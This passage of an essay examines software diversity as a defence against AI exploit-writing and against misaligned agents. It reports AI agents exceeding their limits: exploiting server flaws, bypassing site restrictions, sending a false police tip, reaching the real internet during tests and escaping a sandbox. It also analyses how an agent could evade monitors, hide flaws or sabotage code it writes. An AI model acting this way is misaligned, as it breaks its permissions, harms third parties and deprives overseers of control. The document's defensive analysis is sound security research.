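| Chance of an exploit that works on a particular machine | 18% | 26% |
| Chance of an exploit that works on every machine | 18% | 6% |
| Chance of an exploit that works on at least one machine | 18% | 92% |

The variants make it much less likely that an attacker can compromise the whole company with one exploit, but they make each machine less safe. The last row matters most if the machines share a network and trust each other, because an attacker can enter through any of 123 different flaws instead of 10.

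The better arrangement depends on the damage. If there are a million machines and each one that attackers break into costs $100, the expected loss is about $18 million a year with one program and $26 million with variants. The variants are still worth having if an exploit that works on every machine would cause more than about $63 million in additional damage, for example through a nationwide failure of hospitals or cars.

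The number of new flaws also matters. If the company finds and fixes six of the 12 new flaws in each variant before using it, each machine has nine flaws, one fewer than before. An AI scan like Hacktron's could do some of this work. But code becomes safer as people use it and report problems, and a defender who replaces every variant each week doesn't leave time for this.

The 2% figure may be too high for the new flaws, because attackers have less reason to study a variant that runs on only a tenth of the machines. If each new flaw instead has a 0.2% chance of being exploited, the risk to a particular machine falls to 8%, well below the 18% for a single program. This protection depends on how much effort an attacker needs to search each variant for flaws.

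## Tests of AI attackers against rewritten code

AI agents can now do that searching, and three studies from 2026 tested whether rewriting a program makes its flaws harder for agents to find. In all three, the rewritten programs kept their known flaws, so any protection comes from hiding them. Other studies measured what an AI attacker spends to write an exploit or port one to a different version of a program.

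### Renamed and padded code

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest changes on 16 small Python hacking puzzles in which the solver has to recover a secret piece of text. Their tool made 23 more versions of each puzzle by replacing names, inserting useless code or running the program through an obfuscator to make it hard to read. Thirteen configurations of nine models from 2025 tried every version five times and could run code as they worked.

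| Version of the puzzle | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| One kind of insertion (comments, functions, conditions or loops) | 88.5% to 97.0% |
| All four kinds of insertion | 64.0% |
| All four kinds, with names replaced | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The version with all four kinds of insertion was about as long as the versions with one kind, so the difficulty seems to have come from the mixture rather than the amount of extra code.

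The table understates the obfuscator's effect because three of the puzzles only require running a script, which obfuscation doesn't prevent. If agents solved those three every time, they solved only about 5% to 12% of the other 13 after obfuscation.

In about 98% of the failed attempts, the agent used up its budget of 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) rather than giving a wrong answer. In one, the agent worked out that the obfuscator had compressed the code, but a mistake in its decompression script used so much of the budget that it couldn't finish. An attacker willing to pay for longer attempts could probably have solved many more of the puzzles.

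### Edits copied from real programmers

Ordinary maintenance can also hide a flaw. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* that an agent that found a flaw in one version of a program often missed it in the version saved just before or after. In one case, a programmer had moved two function calls in the Mongoose networking library into separate files. The code behaved as before and still had the flaw, but the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

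Zhu and colleagues then collected recurring edits from about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ programs and tested the 21 most common. These included moving repeated code into a shared function and replacing a series of conditions with a lookup table. An inexpensive AI model applied the edits without knowing where the flaw was. They kept an edited program only if it passed the project's tests, gave the same outputs as the original on inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing, and still failed on the known malicious input.

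The programs came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software. The agents had to write an input that triggered a program's flaw, and each attempt was limited to $2 or 100 steps. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on code with one of the 21 edits. Simple obfuscation, such as renaming, lowered it only to 26.9%.

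Stronger models also did worse on the rewritten code. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate on the original code, at 63.3%, but fell to 36.8% on the rewritten code and to 20.0% when the team combined three edits. Claude Mythos 5.2 fell from about 48% to about 22%.

In tests with six of the most effective edits, letting GPT-5.6 Sol spend up to $8 per attempt raised its success rate to about 42%, still roughly 20 percentage points below its rate on the original code. The team also gave the agent $8 to rewrite the code more clearly before it looked for the flaw. When the instructions named the defender's change, the agent regained about 26 percentage points against simple obfuscation but only 3.5 against the edits copied from programmers.

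These results probably overstate the protection. The agents had instructions to read the source code and not to build or run the program. In a sample of 109 failed attempts, 80% ended with the agent submitting an input that didn't work. A real attacker would run the program, see that the input had failed and try again.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated each attempt up to nine times and found that the average success rate hardly changed. But an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in nine would be 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because an agent that fails on a program once is more likely to fail on it again.

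The choice of programs is another problem. The published success rates suggest that the main test used only about ten programs, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved within 20 minutes. Selecting programs this way favors versions that happened to be easy for that agent, so almost any edit might make them harder. Reversing four of the edits, for instance by putting shared code back where it came from, also made flaws harder to find.

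A second test, on eight programs chosen at random, shows that selection can't explain the whole effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, Claude Opus 5's from 8.3% to 2.6%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 20.8% to 9.8%. Memorization could still explain some of the drop, because CyberGym's flaws are public. A model may have seen the original code and its flaw in training, and an edited version would be less familiar.

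### A tool made to mislead AI agents

*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on flaws that became public after the models' release, so public reports of the flaws could not have been in the training data. It introduces AntiAgent, a tool for hardening JavaScript programs, which companies often have to distribute as readable source code.

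AntiAgent's rules came from a search on 40 small programs with known flaws. An AI model changed a program, an AI agent looked for the flaw, and the search kept the changes that misled the agent. One successful change adds code that makes a cleaned copy of the user's input but never uses it, so the program appears to check the input. The researchers turned the successful changes into 111 fixed rules and inspected each by hand.

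A model protects a new program by choosing which rules to apply and where, but it writes no code itself. This keeps the program's behavior the same, and nobody needs to know where its flaws are.

The main test used 40 real applications, which averaged about 37,000 lines of code and had one known flaw each. Four agents searched the original and protected versions. The cost per flaw given below is each agent's total bill divided by the number of known flaws it found.

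| Agent and model | Found in original | Found after AntiAgent | Reduction | Cost per flaw, original | Cost per flaw, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 30.0% | 52.0% | $0.48 | $1.23 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 45.0% | 55.0% | $0.86 | $4.55 |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 27.5% | 60.7% | $0.28 | $1.44 |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 35.0% | 60.0% | $3.35 | $22.57 |

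AntiAgent made finding a flaw 2.5 to 6.7 times as expensive. In the earlier profit model, hiding alone made the attack unprofitable only when it raised that cost about tenfold. A criminal who will take any flaw in any program can still find plenty at these prices. An attacker who needs a flaw in one particular program is worse off, because the agent may miss it altogether.

The agents also raised more false alarms in the protected programs. Of the flaws Claude Code reported, 78% were real in the original programs, compared with 49% in the protected ones.

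Knowing about the defense helped more here than against the edits copied from programmers. A warning that the code might be misleading raised Codex's success rate from 30.0% to 37.5%. The rate rose to 42.5% when Tian and colleagues also described the kinds of rules and removed comments and unused code. With all of this help, the defense reduced Codex's success rate by 32% instead of 52%.

Programs protected by AntiAgent took 11% longer to run, were 37% larger and passed all 10,062 of their projects' tests. Programs rewritten by JS-Obfuscator, a conventional obfuscator, passed 88.46% of the tests, and those rewritten by the Familiar Pattern Attack, which uses an AI model to insert misleading code, passed 68.52%. AntiAgent cost an average of $1.94 per program, after a one-time cost of $731 to find the rules.

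The researchers also had an AI model rewrite the programs in one pass without the rules. Codex found as many flaws in these versions as in the originals, and they passed only 79.13% of the tests. This was one model's attempt, but it suggests that asking a model to rewrite a program doesn't reliably hide its flaws. The edits in the CyberGym tests did hide flaws, but those edits followed specific patterns, and the agents looking for the flaws couldn't run the code.

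### When the attacker has another copy

Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the program from before the changes. This is false for open-source software, whose original code anyone can download. An attacker can search the original, where Claude Code found every known flaw, and then attack the protected version. All 40 known exploits still worked on the protected programs without adjustment, so AntiAgent would provide no protection in that situation.

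A company that has never published its source code can meet the assumption more easily. But if it distributed readable JavaScript for years before adopting AntiAgent, attackers may have kept an older release with the same flaw.

Giving every user a different version creates a similar weakness, because an attacker with several users' copies could search them all, find the flaw in whichever is easiest and use the same input against the rest. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, every version the team kept still failed on the same known input. An edit that misleads one model can also help another. Adding locks around shared data cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 30.0% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%.

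When variants share a flaw, distributing more of them makes the flaw harder to hide, because each version an attacker can obtain is another chance to find it.

### Misleading the defender's own reviewers

Defenders use the same AI models to look for flaws, so code that misleads an attacker's agent can mislead theirs too. If a company applies AntiAgent just before release, its reviewers can look for existing flaws in the original code. But any flaws the rewriting introduces exist only in the rewritten code, where reviewers are more likely to miss them.

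Checking by hand is possible on a small scale. Zhu and colleagues inspected 63 edited programs and judged 58 to be equivalent to the originals. The other five handled missing values differently. For example, one program originally crashed when a request left out the name of a compression method, whereas the edited version chose a default method. This change is an improvement, but it passed all the automatic checks, and a harmful change could do the same.

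If a company writes variants independently, reviewers have to check every variant because there is no single original to read. An agent may find a flaw in one variant and miss the same flaw in another. But the company has all the variants, so when an agent finds a malicious input for one, the company can easily try it on all the others. An attacker can try it only on the copies they have obtained.

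People outside the company also find flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic's researchers report such flaws to the software's maintainers. If published code misled AI agents, maintainers would receive fewer reports of real flaws and more false reports.

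Tian and colleagues acknowledge that AntiAgent could impede legitimate security reviews or help someone conceal a flaw in malicious code. They plan to release it only to people whose intended use they have reviewed. They argue that the benefit outweighs the risk because attackers already use AI agents and defenders have had no countermeasure. But defenders can also use agents to find and fix flaws, which protects a program even from an attacker who has the original code.

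### What it costs an AI attacker to write an exploit

Finding a flaw is often cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost roughly $10,000. Many such findings only let an attacker crash a program, and turning a flaw into an exploit that takes control is usually harder than finding it.

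AI models became much better at writing exploits in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues had an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, try several hundred times to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It succeeded twice, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Epoch AI, which compares models across many benchmarks, also judged Mythos Preview to be a big jump in exploit-writing ability.

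Two other studies measured how often Mythos Preview could exploit a known flaw when given the patch for it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested it on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, with V8's normal defenses switched on, including ASLR. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested it on Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel.

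| Target | Source code available | Flaws tested | Flaws exploited | AI cost per flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Yes | 41 | 18 | about $1,400 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Yes | 18 | 8 | not reported |
| Windows kernel | No | 21 | 8 | about $2,000 |

The V8 figure is an estimate based on three attempts per flaw at an average cost of $204 each, including failed attempts. Under the same conditions, none of the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested gained full control of V8. GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

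The V8 test also shows that once an attacker has a good exploit, a random memory layout adds little to the work of porting it. The grading program ran each exploit three times, rearranging memory each time, and counted it only if it worked in all three runs. An exploit that passes must adjust itself to each layout. Snow and colleagues built one that did this in 2013, but now an AI model writes the exploit.

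A software maker that fixed its variants one at a time could face attacks on the rest the same day it released the first fix. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices.

The Windows result suggests that keeping source code private doesn't hide a flaw for long once a patch is out. Mythos Preview had only the compiled programs, a comparison of the versions before and after the patch, and Microsoft's short public description.

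These tests left out parts of a real attack. The model could use the patch to see where to look, and the Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine by itself, without the rest of the browser's defenses. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. But the results are from the first half of 2026, and newer models can probably exploit more of the same flaws.

At $2,000 per exploit, an attacker could often afford to start from scratch for every variant. With the profit model's million machines worth $1 each, a defender would need more than 500 equally common variants before the machines running each variant were worth less than the exploit for it cost. Adapting a working exploit should be cheaper than starting from scratch.

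### Moving a working exploit to another version

*CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of the cost of porting exploits with AI. The team started with 97 known flaws in Python web software and a working exploit for each. They tried each exploit on up to five releases just before the earliest one that vulnerability databases list as affected. Two people worked separately on each release, with an hour to adapt the exploit if it failed.

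| Result | Older releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original exploit worked unchanged | 22 | 7% |
| An adapted exploit worked | 127 | 43% |
| The release did not have the flaw | 61 | 21% |
| Undetermined | 87 | 29% |

These rows separate two effects that most studies of variants combine. The flaw was absent in 61 releases. In another 127, the flaw was present but the exploit broke, and a person could repair the exploit within an hour. In a pilot study, half of the successful repairs took 17 minutes or less.

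The team then gave the 127 repairable cases to AI agents. Each agent had the working exploit, the source code of the older release, a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and a system to test the result on. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 58.3% of cases. An automatic tool that could change only the exploit's malicious input succeeded in 8.7%.

The runs cost about $926 in total across 18 combinations of model and agent software. This is about 40 cents per attempt and a little over $1 per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. Many of those failures came from the weaker models, so the cost for a good model may differ, but it is clearly far below $2,000.

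Most of this saving comes from starting with a working exploit. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues withheld that exploit and the description of the system it needed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. The first exploit therefore makes the others much easier to produce, so an attacker gains an economy of scale even when the versions differ.

Some differences between versions were much harder for the agents to overcome than others. If a function had only moved or changed its name, the best agent succeeded 84.5% of the time. If the original route to the flaw no longer existed and the agent had to find another, no agent succeeded in more than 37.9% of cases. For example, an input that made one release of the Django web framework run very slowly had no effect on an older release, where the same function was vulnerable only to a different kind of input.

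This suggests that variants are harder to attack when they process input in different ways, so that an input that reaches the flaw in one doesn't reach it in another. That requires a different design for part of the program. Changing names or moving functions probably adds very little to the work of porting an exploit between variants.

At 40 cents per attempt, the cost of porting an exploit hardly matters, and variants protect machines mainly when the agent fails. If all 100 variants in the profit model had the flaw and an agent ported the exploit to 58.3% of them, the attacker's profit would fall from $900,000 to about $483,000. Only about $40 of that loss would be the cost of running the agent, and the rest would come from failed ports.

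The 58.3% figure may be too low for a current attacker, because each agent had only one attempt per case and Claude Opus 4.6 is not among the strongest models at the end of 2026. The figure may also be too high, because the agents faced only cases that a person had already solved within an hour. This excluded another 53 of the older releases, in which the flawed code appeared to be reachable but neither person could make the exploit work.

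### One exploit against many AI-written variants

No published study appears to have tested one working exploit against a large set of variants that AI models wrote freely. Existing studies approximate this test in different ways, and their results vary widely.

All 40 exploits worked unchanged after AntiAgent rewrote the programs. Its rules preserve the program's behavior exactly, and most of these flaws don't depend on where code is in memory, so there was little reason for the exploits to break. JS-Obfuscator stopped three of the 40 exploits and the Familiar Pattern Attack stopped seven, but both also damaged the programs. Zhu and colleagues have no comparable figure because they kept only the versions on which the known input still worked.

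At the other extreme, the unchanged exploit worked on only 22 of the 149 older Python releases with a flaw (15%). That share is probably lower than usual, because the team tested only releases that the databases had left out, and the databases are more likely to include a release if the published exploit works on it. Among the competing products that Han and colleagues studied, one exploit usually worked on every product that shared the flaw.

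AI-written variants could resemble any of these, depending on whether a model translates the program line by line or writes a new one from a description.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have several models write dozens of versions of a program and find an exploit for one of them. They would run the exploit unchanged on the others, then give an AI agent a fixed budget to adapt it wherever it failed. People would also have to check each version for the flaw, since an agent's failure doesn't prove the flaw is absent. The websites that Kordonsky and colleagues generated from reworded prompts could be a starting point.

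The experiment should also vary what the attacker can see. The agents in the porting tests had the source code of every version they attacked, as an attacker would with open-source software. If every customer has a private variant, an attacker might have the code for only one copy and have to attack the others without seeing their code. Bittau and colleagues' blind attack shows that this can work for a simple overflow, but it is unknown how well AI agents can port other kinds of exploit to a program they can't read.

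## What diversity can and cannot do to contain a misaligned agent

A misaligned agent is an AI system acting on goals that its developers or operators did not intend. If one works inside a company, its job may be to read and edit the company's software, so it may be able to read the code it attacks. The company can contain the agent with a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and system functions it can reach, and with monitors that watch what it does. Sandboxes and monitors are also programs with flaws, and a company could vary them too.

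Nobody appears to have tested directly whether software diversity can contain a misaligned agent. Most of the argument relies on inference from experiments with outside attackers and from incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

### What an insider can see and change

An outside attacker often has one copy of a program and doesn't know which variant a target runs. An agent inside the company may have much more access. The table gives the likely effect of each kind of access, inferred from the earlier experiments.

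| What the agent can do | Flaw absent | Exploit broken | Flaw hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code of every variant | Still protects | Porting gets cheaper | Mostly lost |
| Run private copies | Still protects | The agent can fix failures unseen | Weaker, because the agent can test guesses |
| Read build records and random seeds | Still protects | Lost if it depends on a secret in the records | Mostly lost |
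| Write the variants or change how the company builds them | Lost if the agent adds a flaw | Lost | Reversed, because the agent can hide its own flaws |

Hiding a flaw works worst against an insider. AntiAgent made flaws harder to find only for attackers without the original program, which a company normally keeps in its code repository. Breaking exploits works a little better. Even with access to all the source code, the best of the agents that ported exploits between Python releases failed in about 40% of cases.

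Under the scheme with two versions of every function, the build record that lets a maker rebuild a customer's program after a crash would let an agent rebuild it too. A memory layout that the system chooses at startup isn't in any build record, so an agent can't find it there. Paired variants, where one's addresses begin with 0 and the other's with 1, don't rely on a secret, so reading about them doesn't help the agent.

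Reading a variant's code doesn't let an agent exploit a flaw the variant lacks, but an agent that can read every variant can search them all and pick the weakest.

A company can therefore keep more of the benefit of diversity by restricting access to seeds and build records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Doing the same for seeds and build records would probably take little effort.

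### What agents have done when they met a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts unintended actions by its Claude models into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool.

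Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Changing memory layouts or compiled code would probably have prevented few of these actions. A form accepts a submission whatever the memory layout of the software behind it, just as the flawed invoice server answers any request. A rewritten website might have enforced its restrictions better, but only if the new author thought of the gap. Anthropic chose a simpler remedy. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

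More serious incidents had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet.

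Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and noted that the models did not need to break out of anything. A hundred different sandboxes with the same wrong setting would have let the same traffic through. The US Air Force's advisers preferred uniform software because of configuration mistakes like this one.

By contrast, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. A second layer with different code might have stopped them. Anthropic searched its own recent internal evaluations and found no such escape, although models had used various configuration mistakes inside the sandboxes.

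Agents also get many attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned internet access on. Companies run some evaluations thousands of times. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on each run, it has a 63% chance of finding one in 10,000 runs.

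None of this is good evidence about an agent that is plotting against its developers. In the four incidents with the outside partner's tests, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents. An agent with a hidden goal would have reason to be more careful.

The closest test of a worse agent is a simulation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or were vulnerable to it. In simulated scenarios, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

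### Stacking different layers or spreading them across sites

At best, diversity means an agent would have to exploit several different flaws to get out. How much this helps depends on where the company puts the differences.

Suppose a company runs agents at ten sites, and any given sandbox program has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can find and use. If flaws in different programs are independent, the chances are:

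| Arrangement | An agent can escape from at least one site | Agents can escape from all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One sandbox program everywhere | 2% | 2% |
| A different program at each site | 18% | practically zero |
| Two different programs, one inside the other, at every site | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A misaligned agent may need only one escape, particularly if it can then copy itself or interfere with the other sites. In that case, the second arrangement is about nine times worse than no diversity, and the company should stack different layers instead.

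The estimated 0.04% chance of escape from stacked sandboxes is too low if the layers tend to have the same flaws. If a flaw in the inner sandbox means a 30% chance of a usable flaw in the outer one, the chance of escape is 0.6%. One kernel flaw may defeat two sandboxes that rely on the same operating-system kernel, as Copy Fail showed for Linux systems from four suppliers. Two layers that share a configuration file can both have the wrong network setting.

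Different variants can also expose an agent by making its exploits fail. Suppose an agent has an exploit that works on one machine and has to port it to five others, each running a different variant with the same flaw. If each attempt succeeds independently at the 58.3% rate from the Python tests, the agent has about a 7% chance of getting into all five without a failure. If all the machines ran identical software, the original exploit might never fail.

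A failed attack helps defenders only if someone notices it. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Software variants could give such a system more failed attempts to detect. This benefit mostly disappears if the agent can practice on private copies, where its failures don't alert anyone.

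### Combining monitors

Monitors can also differ. One might use an AI model to read an agent's reasoning while another applies fixed rules to network traffic. If each misses 10% of escape attempts, their misses are independent, and an alarm from either counts as a detection, the pair misses only 1%.

To save money, companies often run monitors in sequence, so that the second reviews only what the first flags. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work this way. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This arrangement makes a huge search affordable, but it misses an incident if either stage does. If two monitors each independently miss 10% of incidents, the sequence misses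 19%.

Counting every alarm means more false alarms, which lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged defective training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as mistakes, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Variants that crash for ordinary reasons would add more false alarms.

Each additional monitor or sandbox also adds code that the company has to trust. A monitor usually has extensive access and must process whatever the agent produces, so a flaw in it may do more harm than a flaw in an ordinary program, as happened with CrowdStrike's Falcon. If a company has 1,000 hours for human review, using ten sandboxes instead of one leaves an average of 100 hours to review each.

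### A back door that is missing from the source code

Even a perfect review of every variant's source code might not be enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why with the example of a compiler, whose output is called an executable. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the current compiler to build the next one. The attack combines three ideas:

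1. **A program can reproduce itself.** Someone can write a program that outputs a copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra code.
2. **A compiler can retain something its source code no longer explains.** Suppose programmers want the symbol \v to mean a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. After that, the source code can define \v simply as \v, because the installed compiler already translates the symbol correctly.
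3. **A compiler can recognize what it is compiling.** Thompson's altered compiler recognized the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. It also recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.

Once the altered compiler is installed, the attacker can delete the alterations from the source code. Every later compiler built with the altered one will still contain them. Someone who reads the source code of both the compiler and the login program will find nothing wrong.

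Attackers have since targeted real compilers. Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, modified Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they compiled.

A hundred variants with different source code can all have the same back door if one compiler builds them. The multicompiler has the same weakness, since it makes all its variants. A company that worries about a misaligned agent should therefore protect the compiler at least as carefully as the variants.

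### Checking one compiler with another

A second compiler can reveal the back door. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed this method from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code S. In the simplest case, the supplier claims to have built A by compiling S with a compiler that also came from S. The tester has a trusted compiler T from a different source, and proceeds as follows:

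1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. Thompson's compiler would pass this check, but it confirms that the tester has the right source code and settings.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B. B and A contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same job because both come from S.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
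4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, A and B translate code in the same way, though B may run more slowly. Compiling the source code S with A produces another copy of A, and compiling it with B produces C, so C and A must be identical. If A has Thompson's back door, B still lacks it, because T built B from clean source code. C therefore lacks the back door too and differs from A.

If compile(s, k) stands for the result of compiling source code s with compiler k, the test is whether

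compile(S, compile(S, T)) = A

Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers. It detected a back door deliberately placed in one of them, a small Lisp compiler. Another was GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to review that source code. The method also needs a compiler that gives the same output every time. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because the original build may be impossible to reproduce. Wheeler often found that organizations had not recorded enough information to rebuild their own compilers exactly.

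T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it affects the test. Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's finding about shared failures doesn't undermine the method, because two programmers may well forget the same special case in a calculation but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing back door by accident.

A tester can repeat the check with more compilers, and a single clean one is enough to reveal the back door. If each of three trusted compilers independently had a 10% chance of containing something that would hide the back door, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in a thousand. Adding compilers therefore helps the defender, unlike adding sandbox sites, which gives an agent more chances to escape.

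### Who should write the variants and who should check them

People have sabotaged their employers' software with very small changes. Wheeler describes a six-line program that erased a manufacturer's contracts and production software in 1996 and caused an estimated $12 million in damage. Versions of Borland's InterBase database released from 1994 to 2001 contained a back door, which outside developers found within six months after Borland published the source code. A founder of the project believed the back door had an innocent purpose.

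In 2003, an unknown attacker tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel, with a single equals sign where a reader would expect two. The project's tools detected that the code didn't match the official record, and developers soon worked out what the lines did. Comparing code with an official record works badly when the code is freely rewritten, because every line of a variant is new. Two malicious lines don't stand out, so the reviewer has to understand the whole program.

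AI agents may attempt something similar. Anthropic's case studies of misaligned behavior include an agent hiding a code change. Agents also write some of the software they run on. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code uses the version of Bun that Claude ported to Rust.

If a misaligned agent writes all the variants, it can put a flaw it knows about into each one. In the earlier profit model, finding the exploit and porting it between variants would then cost almost nothing. The company might be worse off than with a single program, because it would wrongly believe that the variants protected it.

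A well-intentioned model can cause a weaker form of the same problem. Models tend to repeat their own security flaws, so if the agent and the author of its sandbox are the same model, the agent could learn which flaws to expect by writing a few practice sandboxes. Having another company's model write the sandbox should help, but only partly, because models from different companies share many types of flaw.

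Two copies of one model shouldn't count as separate authors. If the model has a hidden goal, both copies may have it, and they might choose the same sabotage without communicating. Wheeler's argument, which rules out a coincidence between unrelated programmers, doesn't cover this case. A company that wants an independent check would need another developer's model, an older model it has more reason to trust, or people.

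The trusted source may be more useful as a checker than as an author. Wheeler explained why a company shouldn't build everything with the trusted compiler. It might be too slow or lack features, and an attacker would need to corrupt only that compiler. If the company uses it only to check the ordinary compiler, the attacker has to corrupt both. The company can also keep the checker secret, which makes it very hard to prepare an attack against it.

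By analogy, people could write a short, slow program that decides which files an agent may open, and compare its decisions with those of the fast AI-written sandbox. This comparison would be less conclusive than Wheeler's. Two correct sandboxes have different code, so the company can compare only their behavior on the inputs it tests, and a back door may respond to an input it didn't test. Diverse double-compiling can confirm that each variant's executable matches its source code, but not that the source code is safe.

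The same question arises when models test sandboxes. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to escape from its own systems, and asks outside evaluators to do the same under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Any flaw a model reports is worth fixing, whichever model found it. But a misaligned model that reports nothing may have found a flaw and hidden it, so repeating the search with another developer's model makes the result more informative.

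### One small sandbox with a proof

Instead of varying its sandboxes, a company could use a single small one and formally prove that its code follows its specification. Wheeler notes that a simple compiler with few features is much easier to verify than a general-purpose one, and the same should be true of a simple sandbox. We can only infer how the two approaches would compare in practice.

A proof should hold up much better than variants against an insider. It remains valid if the agent reads the source code, runs a million copies or knows the build system, whereas that much access removes most of the protection variants offer. The agent could even write the sandbox and its proof, provided that a trusted program checks the proof and people the company trusts write the specification.

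The proof covers only what the specification describes. If the specification omits a way for information to leave, every site has the same gap. In the incidents with the outside partner's tests, a sandbox that provably enforced its network rules would still have let Claude reach the internet, because the rules were wrong. A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which diverse double-compiling can check, and on the hardware, where Thompson warned that back doors would be almost impossible to detect.

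Small size is also a limitation, because agents need compilers, browsers and large software libraries, and verifying all of that would be too expensive. The company would have to leave those programs inside the sandbox, assume that the agent can take control of them, and verify only the boundary around them.

Different monitors would still be useful around a sandbox that has been proven to work, because an agent can do harm through the connections it is allowed to use, as Claude did with the police tip. Nobody has a formal specification of suspicious behavior, so a monitor can't be proven correct. The best available check on one monitor may be a second one by a different author, using a different method.
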